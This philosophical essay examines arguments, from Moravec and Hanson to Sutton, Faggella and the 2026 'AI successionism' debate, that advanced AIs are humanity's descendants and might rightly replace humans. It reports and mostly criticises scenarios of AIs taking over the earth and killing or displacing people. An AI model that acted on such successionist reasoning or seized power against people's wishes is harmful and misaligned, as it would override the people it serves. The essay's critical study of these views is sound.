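Mowshowitz's example of ancient China suggests that shared human nature might guarantee little about a society's values. Shimao, a walled city in what is now northern China, was flourishing in 2000 BC. Its people presumably loved their children and laughed at each other's jokes, but archaeologists have found dozens of human skulls in pits beneath one of its gates, apparently from sacrifices.

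Suppose a woman would give a society 60 points for love, friendship and curiosity, and up to 40 for keeping her own culture's ideals. A society that kept all the feelings and a tenth of the ideals would score 64. But she would also deduct points for cruelty, and if the society enslaved half its people, she might deduct 100, leaving it with minus 36. The floor argument gives her reason to expect good things in the future, but it doesn't show that they will outweigh the bad.

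A defender could reply that human nature also helps people correct their mistakes. Slaves resent slavery, and their owners can understand why, since they would hate it themselves. That gives later generations some chance of reform, though slave owners have often ignored for centuries what they understood.

### Taking the side of humans

People might also side with later humans out of loyalty, whatever they expect those humans to value. Williams defends this kind of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*. He thinks that favouring humans need only express that they are more important to us. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, for example, we try to rescue them without first asking about their mental abilities. Williams denies that such loyalty requires humans to be important to the universe, because he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything is important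 or unimportant.

The philosopher Peter Singer considers favouring someone for being human a prejudice like racism. He thinks "she's one of us" is a bad reason in both cases. In his view, killing a person is especially serious because of their self-awareness, rationality and similar capacities, which not every human has.

Williams answers that racists who have to justify themselves rarely stop at "he's black". They also make claims about intelligence or character, which are false and protect their own position. People who say "it's a human being" don't usually rely on any further claim. Williams also asks why self-awareness should matter if being human does not. If self-awareness matters because we care about it, then being human matters too, because we also care about that. If it matters because the world is better for containing self-aware creatures, Williams thinks Singer's side has brought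 back the cosmic point of view.

According to Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), the philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no false claims to support it. This is a good objection, since such a person would be no less racist. Williams himself concedes that the difference he describes does not rule out that favouring humans is a prejudice. Grau, who defends Williams, thinks the difference does show how deep the attachment to humans goes.

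Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines that we discover half the people around us are made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that this would show only that the biologist's concept of species doesn't matter to us, since we would still count our silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense.

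Grau's reply is convincing, but it makes loyalty to humans a weaker reason to accept every possible descendant. If the silicon neighbours count as human because they live and feel as we do, then any of our own descendants who stopped living and feeling that way might not count.

Williams ends with visiting aliens who are kind, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They would painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He then supposes they might decide this part of the universe would be better without us, and asks, "Which side are you on?" Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right, even if that really did require removing our species. Savulescu thinks that self-interest could justify resistance, but that we might have reason to create vastly superior beings instead of continuing the human line. Acting on that reason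 would mean replacing human descendants, which is incompatible with accepting them.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, later found some room for a weaker loyalty to humanity. They return to the burning building, where you can now save only a benevolent alien or a human. They think you must save the alien over a permanently unconscious human, but may perhaps save an ordinary human over the alien. They suggest that the biological and cultural history through which humans together developed their most valuable abilities could justify this preference. But they think this history gives only a weak reason, secondary to what we owe any person, human or not.

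### Common ancestry

People sometimes speak of humanity as a family, which suggests that common ancestry might itself create duties. *Slandering Speciesism* objects that most theorists mention the brotherhood of man only to dismiss it as absurd. This idea of kinship has a clear advantage over arguments that appeal to intelligence or language, because it includes humans with severe cognitive disabilities, who are as much our relatives as anyone else.

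*Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* tests whether distant kinship creates a duty to help by comparing two strangers who need a large loan. One is your seventh cousin. The other, called Unrelated, grew from an infant that scientists built out of nonliving material. He went to adoptive parents by mistake and has lived an ordinary human life without knowing his origin. He shares no ancestors with you, yet your reasons to help him seem just as strong as your reasons to help your cousin. If so, being seventh cousins creates at most a negligible duty. More distant relatives can hardly have a stronger claim, and the most distantly related people alive may be about fiftieth cousins.

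A long-lost brother is a harder case, since many people would feel they owed him more than they owed Unrelated. The paper explains this by the great benefit people get from belonging to a small group whose members put each other first. Helping a lost brother supports the custom that provides such groups. Slightly favouring thousands of seventh cousins would bring little comparable benefit, and would sometimes mean passing over a stranger in greater need.

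The argument leaves slightly more room for duties to one's own descendants. Seventh cousins are 16 generations apart, counting eight back to their shared ancestor and eight forward. A direct descendant in 2300 is only about ten generations away, so ancestry might still be a reason for some duty to them, even though very little genetic relatedness would remain. A direct descendant would be as distant as a seventh cousin after 400 to 480 years.

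### Descendants without pain or love

Descent and shared nature usually go together, but *Decent Conduct toward Animals* points out that members of one species do not have to share a nature, and that some beings might be human by descent yet lack most human characteristics. This could happen if parents in every generation altered their children's genes slightly, always for reasons that seemed good at the time.

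Suppose later generations began by removing their capacity for pain. This would be a large change, but perhaps not an alarming one. Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, has felt almost no pain or anxiety in her life because of rare genetic variations. She has sometimes noticed that she was burning herself only when she smelled it. She is also cheerful and has a family, and nobody who met her would doubt that she shares our human nature. A society of people like her would need another way to notice injuries, and might be worse at understanding other creatures' suffering, but it would still contain most of what we value.

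In one hypothetical future, later generations of parents remove their children's capacity for grief, and eventually for love. By 2600 everyone is healthy, truthful and scrupulously fair. They raise their children well out of duty, and when a child dies they record the death and have another. They obey every rule in our moral minimum, and all descend from people alive today.

A couple who had a loveless child today might well love the child and never regret having it, since parents can love a child who doesn't love them back. But we have no such attachment to anyone in 2600. We can test whether descent could take its place by comparing the loveless people with people like Unrelated, who could inhabit the earth instead. They would have no human ancestors, but they would have the same schools and libraries as the loveless people, and would love and grieve as we do. I suspect most of us would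 rather leave the earth to them. If so, we care more about whether later people share our nature than about whether they descend from us.

Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be confused and upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects future AIs to. He also said that being sad about what a grandchild does is a long way from wishing the grandchild had never been born. So he could be upset by very strange grandchildren and still accept them, particularly if he had known them since they were babies.

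In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2010) opposes radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond anything possible today. He argues that the value of experiences is relative to a species, and that we therefore have a strong reason to remain human. A posthuman might get immense satisfaction from thoughts that no human could follow. On a view like Agar's, that satisfaction could be good for the posthuman without giving human parents a reason to want it for their children.

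The obvious objection to Agar's view is that being human doesn't by itself oblige anyone to stay human, just as being a smoker doesn't oblige anyone to keep smoking. And if value is relative to a species, posthumans too would have good reason to prefer their own lives, and would probably be glad that their ancestors had ignored Agar. But, as with the girl of 14, the fact that they would later be glad is no reason to create them.

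People could change in some ways without losing what we value in them. Pugh and colleagues discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who would not want genetic engineering to remove all our bad features, such as envy, because he thought our faults are part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. A family might similarly keep an old dining table for the conversations they have had around it, though they could easily buy a better one. Pugh and colleagues reply that improving human nature need not mean replacing it, and that longer lives could preserve much of what ageing destroys. They seem to be right about longer lives. We would easily recognise a great-granddaughter as one of us even if she lived to 200 and never envied anyone.

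Asking whether altered descendants would still be human doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* warns that debates like this often confuse a biological sense of "human" with an evaluative one. Someone who calls the loveless people of 2600 inhuman is objecting to their lack of love, and can still agree that they are biologically human.

### A sadist and a kind alien

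Even if human nature stays the same, it doesn't guarantee what a particular person will value. A sadist has a human body and human feelings, and may be good at hurting people partly because he knows what hurts. An alien might have no parents and never cry, yet hate cruelty as much as we do.

Few of us would save a human from a burning building instead of an alien if the human were a sadist who would torture people again. Shared human nature seems to be at most a tiebreaker between candidates who are otherwise about equally good. It should matter even less when we decide whom to trust with power, because a tyrant's victims are no better off if he is human.

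Shared values are not always enough for living together, however. Williams imagines helpful aliens whose faces seethe with what look like worms and who want to live close to us. They might also want to make the whole world more disgusting to us. We could agree with them about honesty and kindness and still be unable to live alongside them. He suggests that a non-aggression pact and a good deal of distance might be best.

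Shared nature also makes it easier to find out what someone's values are. We have long experience of how humans behave when they are frightened, hungry or in charge, and we have designed our courts and elections with that behaviour in mind. An alien could be kinder than any human, but we would have to learn from scratch how to tell whether its kindness was real. Even other humans are difficult to read. For example, a gasp that an outsider might take for distress can be a threat among Trobriand Islanders.

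## The argument that AIs are humanity's children

People design AI systems and train them on human writing, so these systems have a connection to our history that visiting aliens would lack. Some writers conclude that advanced AIs would be humanity's offspring, and that we should feel about them much as parents feel about children who turn out strange.

### From Moravec to Hanson

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its name in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes how inheritance might stop depending on biology. For billions of years DNA carried nearly all the information that living things passed on. Then animals began to learn from one another, people began to talk and write, and machines began to process what people knew. Moravec thought that once machine minds matched human ones,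 culture would no longer need human bodies, and the machines would design their own smarter descendants.

Moravec admitted that it would be disappointing to be "grandly upstaged" by our artificial progeny and to spend a long life hearing them explain their discoveries in baby talk. He proposed that people become machines too. A robot surgeon would copy a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, removing the tissue as each copy proved accurate. Moravec seems to have wanted more than offspring, since parents who are proud of a brilliant daughter don't usually feel a need to become her.

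The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took up the phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), answering the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace worn-out organs, then parts of their brains, until they had made themselves into machines, so he saw little point in talking about "us" and "them". On this view, many of the mind children would be people who had greatly altered themselves. But Minsky also expected people to build new minds from scratch, and asked how many there should be and who should decide what they were like. He left those questions open, though anyone choosing among possible descendants has to answer them.

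The word "children" suggests that the machines would grow up with our values. Moravec came closest to promising this in *Robot* (1998), ten years after *Mind Children*, when he wrote of intelligent machines that will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". Elsewhere he was more guarded. In 1989 he suggested that a robot could learn to be kind if its software registered trouble whenever it detected distress in someone else. Yet he expected the finished machines to resemble us in some ways and otherwise be unlike anything the world had seen.

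Moravec described the future he expected most fully in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). On Earth, robot-run companies would obey laws built into their software, and people would live comfortably on the taxes these companies paid. Enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, he wrote, but a robot "can be constructed to enjoy the role". But some machines would end up in space without owners and redesign themselves as they liked, so the built-in laws would matter less and less. Moravec still expected most of these beings to be decent, because trustworthy ones would find more partners. He also expected the ones that fell behind to be eaten, and thought this might become the routine fate of humans who stayed on Earth too long.

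Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview in Wired magazine, quotes Moravec as saying that the robots' goals and methods "will be imitations of ours", but he was describing robots that people still controlled. He did not think humanity would last long once machines had evolved unsupervised in space. He denied that this would be a demise, since the robots would be "a continuation of us", and a new generation of children does not mean the extinction of the previous one. But parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, while Moravec's humans would lose their planet to their descendants. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

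Moravec expected machines to start with something like our values and then change without any clear limit. He did not expect them to keep agreeing with us, so if their future is comforting, it must be because they descend from us.

Robin Hanson likewise treated future machines as descendants whose values would differ from ours. In 2012, commenting on a chapter about AI risk by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he took a passage about powerful machines that might destroy what people value and replaced the machines with "descendants". The passage still made sense, and Hanson concluded that the danger had little to do with AI. He argued that human power has grown at an increasing rate, and that values have changed faster as a result. Because people live at least as long as before, they see more change in their lifetimes and share the world with younger, more powerful generations whose values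 they dislike. He used the term "value totalitarians" for people who would hold back progress until they could control how values change, though he conceded that their approach deserved consideration.

*2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces Hanson's comment and replies that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but we would not adopt the same policies for it as for our children. Someone therefore has to show that AIs are like descendants in the ways that matter. The post also disputes the suggestion that giving AIs good values is a kind of brainwashing. A child has a temperament before its parents teach it anything, but if one way of building an AI would make it friendly and another would make it hostile, the designers shape its values whichever they choose.

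### Hanson's argument from descent

By 2023 Hanson had an argument that AIs really are like descendants in the way that matters. His Quillette essay can be set out in six steps:

1. A person's "genes" are whatever parts of that person code for their behaviour and their descendants' behaviour.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not in DNA.
3. People are giving these cultural genes to AIs, including tendencies to express and value love, laughter, music, law and liberty, and those AIs will pass them on to the AIs they build.
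4. Future AIs are therefore literally our descendants.
5. Natural selection generally favours creatures that favour their descendants, even descendants very different from themselves.
6. Someone whose instincts say to fight AIs because they are strange is therefore making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson also compares creating AIs to letting people emigrate from Earth. Someone might want to ban emigration because space is so much bigger that its people would eventually dominate, and might even kill everyone who stayed behind. Hanson replies that there are no space people yet, only two kinds of descendants that people on Earth might have, and that selection does not produce a general hostility to one kind. He thinks AIs would spread through the range of possible minds as emigrants would spread through space.

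He has also called partiality towards people on Earth "infertile", meaning that neither genetic nor cultural evolution generally selects for it. Suppose Lutherans will always be 1% of the population, and Earth can hold 10 billion people while the solar system can hold a trillion. There will eventually be 100 million Lutherans if nobody may leave Earth, and 10 billion if people can. A Lutheran who wants the church to grow should therefore oppose a ban on leaving, and so should anyone partial to a family, a language or a nation.

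The example works only because the emigrants' children stay Lutheran. Filling the solar system with AIs would not help the church unless the AIs were Lutheran. Selection also might not remove the preference for Earth. If the ban worked everywhere, there would be no emigrants to outcompete the people who imposed it, at least until someone arrived from another star.

Hanson grants that taking sides might make sense once both groups exist. In 2023 he thought AIs were still decades from being able to replace people at most tasks, so he could treat them as possible descendants rather than rivals. That part of his argument weakens as AI systems become more capable. It also hardly applies to the people alive when the emigrants return. If they had good evidence that the emigrants' grandchildren would come back to kill them, they could object without any prejudice against space people.

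### Descendants or heirs of ideas

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson answers critics who complained that he was using "descendant" as a metaphor by saying that he means it literally. He says that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the later, similar things that it causes, if they share its tendency to cause more. Someone who kicks a pebble into other pebbles has descendants, though friction soon stops the pebbles. A computer virus may have a longer line of descendants, and a novelist's descendants include the novels that other writers go on to produce. The descendants most worth indulging inherit many of your features, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. Hanson thinks advanced AIs will meet these conditions unusually well. People who fear AI would say that AIs fail the condition of doing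 little harm to your other descendants.

One reader objected that very few evolutionary biologists would use the word this way. This matters little by itself, because Hanson can define his terms as he likes if he uses them consistently. But the familiar evidence that animals indulge their descendants concerns parents and their young, and Hamilton's rule explains it by the DNA they share. For his fifth step, Hanson needs evidence that selection also favours indulging people, or machines, that have inherited only one's culture.

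There is some evidence for this. Churches have spread for centuries partly because celibate priests devote themselves to other people's children. But successful religions have also been fierce towards heretics, the cultural descendants who change their teaching. Churches have often treated heretics worse than complete outsiders. If cultural evolution favoured indulging strange descendants, the bishops at Vienne would probably not have threatened to punish people for defending charging interest. Cultural selection seems able to produce either attitude, and the fifth step depends on it favouring indulgence.

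*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post on cultural evolution, argues that Hanson mixes up separate lines of inheritance. A person passes on DNA, ideas and gut bacteria, and each has its own generations. AIs will probably inherit our ideas, but they won't inherit our DNA unless someone makes a considerable effort to preserve it. By Hanson's definition, the post says, the bacteria people excrete would also be their descendants, yet nobody feels bound to favour them. When people protest that AIs might replace their children, one line of inheritance is competing with another, and the protest is not mistaken, at least where DNA is concerned.

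It may be more accurate to call AIs heirs of our ideas than our children. A violin teacher's best pupil is her heir without being her descendant, and the tie between them can matter enormously to her. But then the reason to accept AIs would be cultural continuity, which takes more than a causal link and would depend on what the AIs inherited and what they went on to do with it. Hanson says that AIs are inheriting "pretty much everything about our culture that they are capable of inheriting", but this is also true of a parrot, which can inherit very little. A machine that writes a moving love letter has inherited the ways in which people express love, but it may not have inherited love itself.

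### Whose descendants they would be

Hanson tells all his readers that AIs will pass on "your genes" and are "your descendants", but only a small number of people build AI systems. One critic asked how people would feel if a single family from a different ethnic group and culture were going to produce the earth's entire future population. Most would not be consoled to hear that these people were humanity's descendants.

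People who write contribute to AI systems indirectly, through the text that companies use for training. If a billion people contributed equally, each person's share would be one in a billion, about as small as someone's relatedness to a descendant thirty generations down a family line. An old woman whose language has hardly any written literature would contribute almost nothing.

Hanson could reply that her own words don't matter, because she shares most of her culture with millions of others and the AIs will inherit that. But what everyone shares, like the DNA common to all humans, gives nobody a special tie to anyone. If AIs inherit only what humans have in common, they would at best be collective descendants, like the people of the twenty-third century, whereas the fifth step concerns lineal descendants. Selection favours a mother who feeds her own children, but that doesn't mean it favours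 one who lets them starve so that someone else's cleverer children can eat.

An exception in Hanson's essay further weakens his argument. He allows that some hostility to space emigration might make sense for people who expect their descendants to be less suited to it than other people's. Few families would be in that position, since almost any family might produce an astronaut. But no human couple can give birth to an AI, so almost everyone who has children should expect them to be less suited than AIs to a world that AIs run. The exception therefore covers nearly every parent, unless people can turn themselves or their children into machines, as Moravec and Minsky hoped.

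### What selection favours and what people have reason to do

Even if every step up to the fifth is true and selection does favour people who welcome AIs, a woman who doesn't want AIs to replace her grandchildren can still ask why she should care what selection favours. Selection disfavours contraception too, and few people mind that. Several of Hanson's readers made this objection. One wrote that people seldom give moral weight to descendants simply for being descendants, and instead care about people they know and about humanity because of the traits humans share.

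The objection is more worrying if selection would favour AIs with undesirable traits, as Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. If we should welcome whatever selection favours, we would have to welcome those traits too. The philosopher Maarten Boudry is more hopeful about the traits. He compares AI systems to dogs, which are mostly friendly because people control which ones breed, and points out that developers still decide which AIs to build and release. Both writers judge the outcome by whether the AIs would be dangerous or friendly, and neither treats success under selection as a reason to welcome them.

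Hanson suspects that recent advances in AI have triggered an instinctive fear of strange, powerful rivals. He may only be saying that this fear is misplaced, like a fear of harmless spiders, and not that people should obey selection. That argument is more sensible, but it weakens only those objections to AI that rest on the fear. Someone who has studied how AI systems behave and concluded that they might kill people is not relying on an instinct. And if evolved feelings can be misplaced, so can the tenderness people feel towards their offspring, for example when they feel it towards a machine that someone has described as a child.

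The 2012 argument survives these objections because it doesn't appeal to what natural selection favours. Hanson (2025) repeated it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he summarises them, they argue that the way a mind was trained tells us little about what it will want once it is much more powerful, so powerful AIs will probably want strange things and kill us to get them. Hanson objects that, by the same reasoning, we should fear any descendants who changed through training or selection, including human ones. Some people answered that AIs would change faster, or that human desires are less pliable, but Hanson was not persuaded because he thinks culture makes humans very pliable. His argument doesn't make AIs our children, but anyone who fears AIs should be able to say what makes human descendants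 safer.

### Welcoming AI for other reasons

Other people look forward to AI successors without relying on kinship. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped develop reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. He says in *The future of AI* that AI can be seen as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and that people should then embrace it with courage and pride. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued in 2023 that giving advanced AIs autonomy might one day be desirable and even necessary.

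Sutton argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power. Each of these claims is open to doubt, but even if all of them are true, they don't show that succession is good, just as the inevitability of death doesn't show that death is good. People who can't prevent something have reason to prepare for it and perhaps to make peace with it, but they can still wish it were otherwise, and they may have a good deal of control over when it happens and on what terms.

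Sutton also thinks that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring. If so, we would need some other reason to make that choice, and their being our offspring can't be the reason to welcome them. He complains that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, only mimic people, and he expects future AIs to learn mainly from their own experience. Such AIs would inherit much less from human writing than Hanson supposes, which further weakens the case for calling them our children.

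Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, bases his argument on value. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an episode of his podcast *The Trajectory*, he describes a series of interviews about what sort of posthuman intelligence would deserve to steer the future. He uses the phrase "worthy successor", which Moravec used in 1994. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asks whether we should let AIs carry the flame if they could take it further and have kinds of experience that we can't imagine. Hanson, a guest on the series, raised a different worry, that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt. He thinks it will probably collapse and a more adaptable one will take its place.

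Faggella's argument that the best carrier of the flame should have the earth does not depend on kinship. If astronomers discovered a civilisation of machines around another star, happier and wiser than we are and looking for somewhere to live, the argument would give them as good a claim to the earth as any AI that people built. Hanson's argument would give them no claim, because they would not be our descendants. Faggella also requires a successor to be worthy, so his argument gives nobody a reason to hand over power to an AI that might feel nothing.

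Some people think it would be wrong to hold AIs back because they expect AIs to become our moral superiors. This is a version of the appeal to similar values, because we could recognise an AI as morally better only by standards that we at least partly share, such as honesty or concern for suffering. By most human standards, an AI that took the earth from people who did not want to give it up would be less admirable than we had thought.

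These arguments for replacing humanity conflict with accepting human descendants. People who would give up their great-grandchildren for wiser machines do not accept those great-grandchildren, even if they have good reasons to admire the machines.

### The dispute in 2026

The journalist Sigal Samuel brought these views to a wider audience in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium that Faggella had organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. Other attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Samuel calls the movement "AI successionism" and traces part of its recent growth to effective accelerationism, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 and which favours developing AI as fast as possible.

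Not everyone who attended the symposium agreed with Faggella. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella replied that most people in the room disagreed. Those who disagreed with Carson wanted different things, and some hoped to enhance human beings or merge them with AI. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on. This is Hanson's third step without the rest of his argument, and it sets a low standard for a successor, since a library that outlasted everyone who could read it would also preserve human text.

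Samuel objects that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point. Things are valuable to someone, and "we're valuable to us". Williams held much the same view, and it counts against Faggella's torch. This view still allows for humans to change, and Samuel wants a new humanism for deciding which changes to our species we should welcome.

Samuel's article appeared on 28 May, and The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) followed three days later. It opens with a dinner party in Silicon Valley. According to one guest, the host congratulated everyone on being the last generation that would have to think about having biological children, since they could upload their minds instead. An uploaded mind would be a continuation of its owner, not a child, so the host was looking forward to having no children at all.

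The philosopher Émile Torres, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), thinks this new label hides differences of this kind. Torres argues that many influential people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by independent AIs but still want to be succeeded by posthumans who are "extensions of us", such as uploaded or radically enhanced people. AI successionists, by contrast, would let machines displace us like an invasive species on an island. Torres considers both groups "pro-extinctionist" and worries that readers who hear only about successionism will overlook the first group, which is larger.

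The distinction is useful, since a man who expects to live on as software has an obvious reason to welcome a future that his neighbours would dread. But Hanson fits neither side, because he defends AIs that people build from scratch and argues that they are extensions of us.

The charge of favouring extinction is harder to support. Torres cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits but would carry risks. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say publicly that biological humans should die out. The charge depends on predicting that posthumans would have no use for ordinary people and would not keep them around. That might happen, but many people look after parents who can no longer do anything for them. Moravec imagined robots supporting humanity through a long and comfortable retirement,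 though he did not expect it to last.

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus, took Musk to be saying that machines should replace us. Musk had once opposed that idea. Samuel recalls that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused him of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Musk did not say in his post that humans should disappear, and a bootloader normally stays on the computer after startup. But it no longer controls what the computer does, and it is not a parent of the system it starts.

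Torres also says that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AIs or digital posthumans to take over. This estimate isn't based on a poll, but Samuel also thinks the average person would find the symposium's answers repugnant. A couple don't need their neighbours' permission to have a baby, so comparing AIs to children makes it easy to forget that a takeover would need other people's permission because it would affect them too.

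## Whether acceptance would survive any change of values

Hanson asks people who fear AI why they are not equally afraid of their human descendants, whose values will also change. He assumes that people accept those descendants whatever they come to value. That acceptance might be unconditional, as it would be if natural selection favoured indulging even very different descendants, as Hanson claims in his Quillette essay on mind children. It might instead depend on descendants meeting a minimum moral standard, which human descendants usually have. Or people might only seem to accept later generations, because they don't know what those generations will value and couldn't do much about it anyway.

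Parents accept their living children almost unconditionally, since even most estranged parents seem to want their child back. Attachment cannot lead people to accept those who will live in 2300, so if people accept them at all, it must be for some other reason.

### Carlsmith's reply to Hanson

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* with Hanson's complaint. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and fill the future with things of no value. Hanson thinks AIs will be more like us, and future humans less like us, than these people expect. If he is right, the extra fear of AIs is only prejudice in favour of our own kind.

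Carlsmith doubts that AIs will be so similar. Companies will train them to fit into a human economy, but that doesn't guarantee they will share human values, and laws that protect people may stop working if AIs hold most of the real power. He finds the claim about humans more interesting and grants it for the sake of argument. Suppose that, even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants cared only about something like making paperclips. Their world would be worthless by our standards, and it would still seem so after we had fully understood it and thought it over.

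Carlsmith concludes that anyone who wants the future to have value would then have reason to influence the values of future humans too. Hanson intends his comparison to make us calmer about AI, but it could just as well make us more worried about humans, because finding the same problem in humans is no reason to worry less about AI.

Hanson can point out that the ancient Greeks would have disliked much about us, and that we are glad they didn't fill the future with people more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that our gladness is not a good test, because almost anyone who exists is glad that nobody arranged for people with different values to exist instead. If we mistakenly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't created kinder beings, who would have caused less of it.

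As with the girl of 14, people's later gladness is no guide to whether the choice was right. It might be some evidence that their lives were going well for them, but a life can go well for the person living it even if that person is a torturer.

Carlsmith thinks a better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made us more Greek. On a traditional view of moral progress, they would. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps he would have changed his mind if someone had properly explained why it was wrong. If so, preventing later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

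Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he thinks competition, chance and economic change have altered values far more than reasoning has. If so, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after hearing our best arguments. Carlsmith asks why we should then leave the future as uncontrolled as they did, since our descendants' values might horrify us too.

This reply is convincing only if values would drift that far. Carlsmith himself suspects that Hanson overestimates how much the ancients, on reflection, would object to us. If future humans still loved their friends and hated pain, we would have much less to worry about. Still, the argument makes unconditional acceptance of distant descendants hard to justify, even if some people feel it.

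### What the moral minimum would have to include

Carlsmith writes that liberal tolerance "has never been a blank check". If Bob likes to murder people and is gaining power, it is reasonable to protect your children and try to stop him. A reader of Hanson's 2012 comment similarly noted that people have often had different values from their ancestors, but have not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate those ancestors. If they had, the reader suggested, many more people would want to control their descendants' values.

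The young may have behaved well toward the old for reasons that have little to do with their values. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson notes that working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks kindness does less to prevent this than the threat of punishment and the fear that a successful grab would encourage others, with the grabbers as victims. On this view, older people can rely on the young without sharing their values, as long as the laws hold.

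People in 2300 cannot rob or kill anyone alive today, so a minimum standard for their values would have to cover how they treat one another and what their lives contain. One of Hanson's readers imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter. The hunter would not understand most of it and might mourn what had gone, but would see families, love and beauty. A future of spotless, empty houses, maintained by machines whose only goal was cleaning, would contain nothing the hunter valued.

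Nobody in those empty houses would break any rule against murder. The loveless people of 2600, who keep every rule but cannot grieve, also meet the ordinary moral minimum, yet many of us would prefer to leave the earth to others. So if acceptance has a condition, it must require descendants to have some of the things that make life worth having, as well as decency.

It is also doubtful that human descendants have usually met their ancestors' minimum standards, which for a devout Roman might have included honouring the gods. We think we have met them because we judge ourselves by our own.

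### Disliking control without liking the outcome

Hanson thinks that trying to control descendants' values could be worse than the drift it was meant to prevent. A central power would have to stop every group in the world from creating descendants with unapproved values. In his 2012 comment, he doubted that this was feasible and was wary of giving anyone so much power. He added that although we teach children values, we are often revolted by brainwashing so extreme that the children can no longer question what they have learned.

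Controlling values could also do harm. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that a civilisation that clung to its inherited values would slowly rot and have less influence than it might have had. But he admits in Quillette that humanity may have been lucky that change has benefited it so far, and that a central power that allows only widely approved changes may be worth considering.

He also doesn't seem especially pleased with where values are going. He says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, while discussing an essay called "Beware Cultural Drift", that old people find that even their culture's deepest values have changed. His objections to control would apply just as well if the future were going to be dreadful, just as someone can oppose a secret police force while believing that criminals exist.

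In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis described what people fear about such control. He imagined one generation, or a few hundred people within it, gaining the power to decide what everyone after them would value, and he called these people "conditioners". He thought ordinary moral teachers were like old birds teaching young birds to fly, because they were bound by the same morality they passed on. The conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

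In a separate essay on Lewis, Carlsmith argues that Lewis confuses creating a person with changing one. Suppose you can create either Alice, who would care only about paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and beauty. If you choose Bob, you have not broken into Alice's house and altered her brain. Bob is not your slave either. You may have known that he would use his life to create joy, but he can think for as long as he likes about what to do, and nobody punishes him for thinking about paperclips. Carlsmith rejects the idea that freedom is in limited supply and that using some to choose Bob leaves less for him.

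He doesn't think this distinction removes every worry about shaping values, partly because it is hard to apply to young children. A father deciding whether to teach his toddler to share can't first check whether sharing fits her values, because she probably has no settled view yet. The father has to influence her without her agreement, and few people object. We are probably more disturbed by influence that overrides values someone already has, leaves people unable to question what they were taught, or lets a few people shape everyone's values.

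Someone can have any of these worries without liking what people would value if left alone. Suppose a pill would restore a grown man's religious faith without his knowing. His mother could refuse to slip it into his tea and still cry about his atheism. Anyone who judged only by her refusal might think she was content with his beliefs. We could make the same mistake about people who refuse to control the values of those living in 2300. They may respect those future people, or fear whoever would do the controlling, and still dread what those future people will believe.

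### How people feel about a future they cannot picture

Hanson says that in four decades among futurists and their audiences, he has found that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future but quickly become uncomfortable when someone describes a distant one in plausible detail. His example is *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of copied human minds. He thinks people usually reassure themselves that such things are science fiction. He also thinks they would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming.

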